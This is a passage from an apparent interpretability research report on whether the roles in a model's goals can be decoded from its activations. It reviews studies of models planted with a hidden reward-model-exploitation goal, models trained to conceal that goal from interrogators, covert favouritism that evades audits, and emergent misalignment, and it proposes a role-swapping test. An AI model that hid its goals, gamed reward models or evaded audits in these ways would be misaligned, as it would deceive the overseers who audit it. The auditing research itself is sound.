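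The same gap exists for binding IDs. Suppose a prompt says that Alice hired Bob and Carol hired Dave. If Alice and Bob share one label and Carol and Dave share another, the model can tell from these labels alone that Alice is paired with Bob, but not which of them did the hiring. Feng and Steinhardt find separate labels for entities and attributes, $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$, which could mark two roles. But the entities and attributes in their tasks are always different kinds of thing, such as people and countries, so any difference between the two labels might only reflect this difference in kind.

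They also tested relations with three parts, in sentences such as "Carol from Italy likes arts". Whichever part they asked about, exchanging one set of labels reduced accuracy to at most 3 per cent, and exchanging both restored it to at least 99 per cent. The mechanism therefore extends beyond pairs, which is relevant to a goal with an agent, a protected party and a threat. However, a name, a country and a hobby are again different kinds of thing, so the label only has to mark which ones belong together.

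A model may also never gather the full set of pairings in one place. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses prompts that put objects in boxes and then change what the boxes contain. Probes on Llama-3.1-70B could not consistently read the overall state of the boxes from the final token. A model that stores information at many tokens and retrieves it when a question calls for it would give the same result, so a failed probe at the end of a prompt is poor evidence that the model lacks the information.

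### Who did what to whom

Thematic roles are the parts that participants play in an event, such as the agent, who does the action, and the patient, who is affected by it. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether models track these roles, using sentences in which either person could fill either role. They studied BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B, which were trained only to predict words and are all small and old by current standards.

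In the first experiment, Denning and colleagues compared each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with two variants. The passive, "The author was saved by the lawyer", changes the grammar but keeps the roles. The reversal, "The author saved the lawyer", swaps the roles without changing the grammar. They measured the cosine similarity between the sentences' states at the full stop or, in BERT, at a special token that stands for the whole sentence.

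In all four models, the original was more similar to the reversal than to the passive, whereas people rated the original as more similar to the passive. The models' states therefore reflect grammar more strongly than roles, but this doesn't show that the roles are missing. A state can have thousands of dimensions, and a small part of it could record the roles clearly with little effect on overall similarity.

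The second experiment looked for such a part. Denning and colleagues wrote 1,200 sentences about giving, in 12 grammatical forms, such as "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They trained a linear classifier on the difference between two sentences' states to decide whether the sentences had the same giver and receiver. To keep it from relying on a particular form, they trained it on ten forms and tested it on the other two.

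Accuracy was mostly below 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best result, from layer 5 of GPT-2, averaged about 63 per cent but ranged from 32 to 99.5 per cent depending on which forms were left out. Denning and colleagues conclude that the hidden states show little evidence of role information.

The design may have made that information hard to find. Suppose a model marks the roles perfectly, by adding a vector $v$ when the man gives and subtracting it when the woman gives. Along this direction, the difference between two sentences is then 0 if they have the same giver, and $2v$ or $-2v$ if they have different givers. No linear boundary puts 0 on one side and both $2v$ and $-2v$ on the other. If both signs are equally common, a linear classifier gets at most three quarters of the pairs right. Denning and colleagues also tried giving the classifier both states side by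 side, which did no better, but that version has the same problem. A more direct test would be to train a probe to identify the giver, the man or the woman, from single sentences.

The choice of token also matters. Denning and colleagues read from the full stop because, in three of the models, no earlier token has access to the whole sentence. But a model could store the roles at the verb or the nouns instead.

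Attention gave a clearer result. Denning and colleagues measured how much each head in BERT attends from one content word to another, and trained the same kind of classifier on these weights. The classifier reached 79 per cent on the best head. In this head, the verb attended more to the giver than to the receiver, and the receiver attended more to the giver than vice versa. This held across most of the grammatical forms, so the head's attention seems to depend on the roles and not just on word order.

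This is some of the best evidence here that a language model computes roles, but it comes from one old model of a different design. In BERT, tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. The analysis requires this, so Denning and colleagues could not apply it to the other three models. They also did not test whether changing the head's attention changes BERT's predictions.

*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) adds a causal test of models without further training, using a dataset that turns roles into questions, such as "Who took a walk?" for the agent. Neurons that respond selectively to agents were causally important in small models but interfered in large ones. Neurons selective for the time of an event were important at every size. So the neurons found for a role in one model do not reliably show how a larger model handles that role.

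Questions like "Who took a walk?" are also easy to answer when the sentence mentions only one person. Denning and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier studies that found role information using natural text, where a model can often predict the roles from what is plausible. A dog is more likely to bite a postman than the reverse, and a probe that has learned this will appear to read roles.

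### Telling a role from a pair

Denning and colleagues' first experiment contains the two comparisons that a test of roles needs. The measurement should change when two entities of the same type swap roles and stay the same when only the wording changes, such as from active to passive.

Findings about enrichment and affine maps concern attributes, with the roles given in advance, so they do not show how a model represents which argument holds which role. Binding IDs and propositional probes show how a model records which things in a text belong together, but not which role each one holds. The bilinear matrices distinguish the two directions of a relation between people, but only for facts stored in the weights of small models. Only the work on thematic roles addresses roles in the text the model is reading, and its results are the least settled.

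The methods for finding binding IDs could be extended to roles. One could use prompts that say that Alice hired Bob and Carol hired Dave, along with versions that say that Alice was hired by Bob. In a model with a causal mask, the state at "Alice" is the same in both versions, so it can't record whether she did the hiring. The state at "Bob" can, and so can the states at the verb and at the tokens after "Bob". (Feng and Steinhardt found that the token after a name also carried its label.)

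The experimenter would copy the state at "Bob" from the passive version into the active one and ask the model who did the hiring. If the answer changes from Alice to Bob, while the model still pairs Alice with Bob and Carol with Dave, the copied state encodes Bob's role as well as his pairing. If nothing changes, the experimenter would try the state at the verb next.

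## Can a goal's arguments be read the same way

The findings about recalled facts suggest a way to read a model's goals. Set out as an argument, it has four premises:

1. A model gathers an entity's attributes at the last token of its name. An observer can decode them there, and the model uses them from there.
2. For many relations, an affine map leads from one argument to the other.
3. A goal is a relation with arguments, such as who is served, what is sought and at whose cost.
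4. Models represent goals in the same format as the facts they recall.

The conclusion is that an observer who finds the token for one argument can apply the right map and read the others.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. The "many relations" in premise 2 might not include goals. An affine map also links only two arguments, and using a separate map for each role can fail to show which arguments belong together. Suppose an agent protects the user from the company and protects the bank from hackers. One map might return "user" and "bank" as the protected parties, and another "company" and "hackers" as the threats. The maps would return the same words if the agent protected the user from hackers and the bank from the company. A map that took both the agent and the protected party as input could keep each pair together, but the maps researchers have tested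 on facts take only one input.

### A token for the agent

Premise 1 has good support for names that a model knows from training, but a goal stated in the prompt is different. In "the agent protects the user from the company", the words that state the goal come after "agent", so the causal mask prevents the state at "agent" from drawing on them. The observer would have to read a later token, such as the next mention of the agent.

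A goal acquired in training is in the weights, so the attention mask does not block access to it. But there may be no token that names the agent. One candidate is the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a chat. The assistant's whole reply comes after this marker, and chat training links the marker to the assistant's behaviour.

Some evidence suggests that conversations can evoke a goal the way a name evokes facts. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, studied a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden goal. The goal was to get high scores from reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training, by exploiting their known biases. The model learned about these biases from invented documents, which said, for example, that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and to poems followed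 by a verse about the poem.

The researchers broke the model's computation into features, each intended to correspond to one concept, and found a feature that represented the biases. They gave the model 100 short prompts formatted as conversations between a human and an assistant, and the feature was active in all 100. Without that format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem. Five related features were active in 19 to 100 per cent of the conversations and at most 3 per cent of the plain prompts.

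Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted a similar goal in Llama 3.3 70B and ranked features by their total activation at the token for the assistant. One of the top 20 was also active where the model exploited a bias and in the documents that described the biases. But in the original Llama model, it responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry. An auditor who didn't already know the goal might have overlooked this feature, and Sheshadri and colleagues are unsure whether it would have helped.

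The assistant's marker could therefore serve as the subject in at least some models. However, the 100 prompts tested the whole layout of a conversation, so they don't show that the model uses the goal from the marker in particular. The marker also doesn't name a fixed individual. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes how models first learn to play many characters and then, in later training, the assistant. If a conversation leads the model to play a different character, the same marker might introduce an agent with different goals.

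### Fitting a map to an unknown goal

Hernandez and colleagues estimated each map from eight subjects whose objects they already knew. An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no such examples. Each model also has only one assistant, and a single subject can't determine a useful map, because the constant $b$ could supply the answer whatever the matrix $W$ was.

Concealment adds to the problem because the derivatives in an affine map describe how the model arrives at its output. If the model lies about its goal, the map would reproduce the lie. After Sheshadri and colleagues trained their model to resist questioning, it almost never mentioned reward-model biases to an automated interrogator, although it exploited them as much as before. Asking such a model whom it serves would not produce a usable example.

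The observer could avoid both problems by fitting the map on other agents and then applying it to the assistant's marker. Training text describes many lawyers, bodyguards and lobbyists, and a model can conceal the assistant's goal without concealing whom these people work for. Results with the attribute lens are somewhat encouraging because maps fitted on ordinary prompts could often recover the true capital while GPT-J was repeating a false one. But GPT-J was only copying a falsehood from its prompt, and training a model to conceal a goal might change the state the map is applied to.

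Training a reader on the model that is concealing something can make the reader worse at detecting what is concealed. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) tests activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. It reports that oracles trained on a model with a secret word developed a blind spot for that word.

Affine maps also do worst when the answers are individual people or companies, as with chief executives, and these are likely to fill the roles in a goal. But goals may be easier to read than facts. Many of their roles are filled by generic terms such as "the user" or "the developer", and an auditor who suspects particular people or companies can compare a shortlist instead of searching the whole vocabulary. A trained goal might also be much more prominent at the assistant's marker than a chief executive is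 at a company's name. This would help if maps mostly read what a subject already evokes, as Rohweder and colleagues argue. The feature that was active in all 100 conversations is consistent with such prominence.

### Helped or hindered

A map that returns "user" might show only that the user is prominent in the goal, not the user's role in it, such as whether the agent helps or hinders the user.

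To distinguish these possibilities, the maps for the two roles need different matrices. Suppose that $s_1$ is the marker's state in a model that helps the user at the company's expense, and $s_2$ is the state in a model that does the reverse. Let $u_U$ and $u_C$ be the rows of the unembedding matrix for "user" and "company". Leaving out normalization, a map for "who is helped" prefers "user" to "company" by the margin

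$$m(s) = (u_U - u_C)\cdot(\beta Ws + b)$$

The margin should be positive for $s_1$ and negative for $s_2$, so

$$m(s_1) - m(s_2) = \beta\,(u_U - u_C)\cdot W(s_1 - s_2) > 0$$

The constant $b$ cancels out. A map for "who is hindered" must give the opposite answers, so the same expression with that map's matrix must be negative. If the two maps had the same matrix, at least one would get a role wrong, whatever their constants.

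This is a problem because, in the few maps for facts that Rohweder and colleagues decomposed, the constants were mostly what distinguished one relation from another. A constant cannot do this for a goal, since the user might be helped in one model and hindered in another. The maps for word forms and arithmetic show that matrices can be specific to a relation, so a map for roles may be possible, but the evidence from facts about named things gives little reason to expect one.

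### Are goals stored like facts?

Premise 3 is a plausible way to describe goals, but a model may not represent every argument in the description. An assistant that recommends chocolate for every soup makes the user worse off, but it doesn't need to represent who is worse off. If it doesn't, a map for that role would have nothing to read out. An observer could still infer the harm from what the assistant seeks, so the premise is safer if it covers only the roles that affect what the model does.

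Premise 4 is the least certain. The best evidence for it is that the same features were active when the models read about reward-model biases and when they exploited them. This suggests that models represent factual knowledge and the pursuit of a goal in the same format. However, both groups of researchers installed the goal by first training the model on documents that described the biases, so this training may have created the overlap. A goal that a model acquires only through rewards might never be represented as a fact.

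The experiments in the Transformer Circuits Thread also show that a represented goal may account for only part of a model's behaviour. Suppressing the bias features lowered the probability that the model would begin an extra verse after a poem from about 48 to 12 per cent. The model also often followed an answer about law schools with advice to call the emergency services or to vote. Suppression reduced the share of continuations with emergency advice from 42 to 6 per cent and the share with voting advice from 56 to 0 per cent. The model had not been directly trained to add the verse or the emergency advice, so the features seem to support a general strategy.

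Chocolate was different because the model had been trained directly to recommend it. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate", mainly through pathways that started from ordinary recipe features and bypassed the bias features. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so they had some influence. Someone who looked only at the model's representation of its goal could therefore miss much of what causes a habit that serves that goal.

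Facts and goals also differ in what prompts the model to use them. The words "plays the" prompt the model to name an instrument, but a goal can affect behaviour when nobody asks about it. In the poem example, the bias features combined with features for poetry to produce the extra verse. The model may never compute whom it serves as a separate step, and then an affine map would have no such computation to approximate. A trained probe might still find the information, but this would not show that the model acts on it.

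*Pando* (2026), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests whether readings of a model's internals help predict its decisions. An AI agent sees ten of a model's answers, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool, and predicts the model's decisions on new inputs. The tools helped only when they isolated the features that mattered for the decision.

Features can affect behaviour in different ways, so a feature whose removal stops a harmful behaviour doesn't necessarily specify the goal behind it. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines models that misbehave broadly after training on narrow bad examples. Features for misaligned characters could push a model towards misbehaviour or away from it. Other features, less active in the misbehaving models, could restore good behaviour, but suppressing them in the original model often did little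 to cause misbehaviour.

### What experiments with planted goals have recovered

When researchers plant a goal in a model, they can check a reading against a known answer. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such test in this report. It covers 33 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, that had been finetuned to state false facts, give bad advice, express a love of cats or hide a secret word. Only some of these behaviors count as goals, but an auditor might want to discover any of them.

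Minder and colleagues compared each model with the version from before this training. They ran both on 10,000 samples of random web text and calculated the average difference in a middle layer's state at each of the first five positions:

$$\bar\delta_j = \text{mean}\big(h_j^{\text{trained}} - h_j^{\text{original}}\big)$$

They then decoded these differences into words, and also added amplified versions back into the trained model to see what it would write. An AI agent that had both kinds of evidence and could ask the models up to five questions identified the broad subject of the training for 91 per cent of the 33 models. It scored at least 4 out of 5, which required more specific details, for 30 per cent. An agent that could ask up to 50 questions but had no access to the models' internals reached 39 and 1 per cent on the same measures.

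The readings came from unrelated text with no assistant in it, so the observer didn't need a token that named the subject. This also counts against the account in premise 1, because training left traces beyond the end of a name. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces result from overfitting to narrow data. When they mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the data used to plant false facts, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2. Ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace. The method may therefore fail on goals that a model acquires during broad training.

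The grading covered subjects and details, not roles. For the model trained to love cats, the decoded words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", which would fit a model trained to hate cats just as well. The exaggerated text was more informative because it was full of affection for cats. Such text might also reveal whom a goal serves, but the experiment did not include pairs of goals with the roles reversed.

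The two studies of reward-model biases also did not test whether roles can be read from a model's internals. The closest experiment is behavioural. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) trained models to favour one person covertly and confirmed that they rarely favoured others, but did not read the models' internals or swap the helped and harmed parties. A non-exhaustive search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that recover role assignments from a planted goal's internal representation.

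### A test that swaps the roles

A decisive test would use pairs of models whose goals differ only in who fills which role. A harmless version could use an assistant that schedules rooms for invented chess clubs. One copy of a model would learn to give the Alder club the better slots and the Birch club the worse ones, and a second copy would learn the reverse. Both copies would train on the same texts, but with the club names swapped. In each set, both clubs would appear equally often and come first equally often. Researchers would also mix in plenty of unrelated text to avoid the traces that Minder and colleagues found, and check that each copy behaves as intended.

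The reader then has to identify the favoured club from internal states. Let $h$ be the state at the assistant's marker, and let $x$ and $y$ be the states for the two clubs' names in the original model. A bilinear reader, like the one Kim and colleagues used for family relations, compares the clubs by the margin

$$h^T M(x-y)$$

which should be positive if the assistant favours $x$ and negative if it favours $y$. A reader that detects only which clubs matter will name the same club for both twins and so be right half the time. It is better to count a pair as correct only if the reader gets both twins right. The reader that names the same club twice then scores zero, and random guessing scores 25 per cent.

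The clubs used for testing must not appear in the fitting data, or the reader could memorize them. With 12 clubs, the researchers could fit the reader on all 28 pairs among eight of them and test it on the six pairs among the other four. This requires 68 trained copies, all from one original model so that their states are roughly comparable. If the states have 4,096 dimensions, $M$ has more than 16 million entries. The 56 copies used for fitting are far too few to determine them all, so the reader would have to use only a few directions.

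Fitting the reader on text instead would take less work and would test premise 4 directly. The researchers could write thousands of sentences about treasurers and mayors who favour one club over another, fit $M$ to the states at later mentions of these people, and apply it unchanged to the trained assistants. Success on the held-out clubs would be strong evidence that goals share a format with facts about other agents. If this reader failed but one fitted on the trained copies succeeded, the roles could be decoded but would be in a different format.

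The last step is to intervene. If $v = M(x-y)$, the margin is $v \cdot h$, and the edit

$$h' = h - 2\,\frac{v\cdot h}{v\cdot v}\,v$$

reverses its sign while leaving everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. If the model uses the roles that the reader has found, the assistant should now give the better slots to the other club. It should also keep scheduling competently, and a random change of the same size should have no such effect. The reversal matters because an edit that merely stopped the favouritism might have damaged the goal without changing who fills its roles.

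The researchers should also replace the marker's whole state with its twin's. If this reverses the favouritism but the edit along $v$ doesn't, the direction the reader found probably only correlates with the roles. If neither works, the marker may be the wrong place to intervene, or one place among many. Transformer Circuits Thread researchers observed that the same features are often active at many neighbouring positions, and the trained weights can bring the goal back at every later token. The next attempt would therefore have to edit all the positions from the marker onwards. Even if that reversed the favouritism, it would not show which weights store the goal, just as successful edits to facts don't show where those facts are stored.
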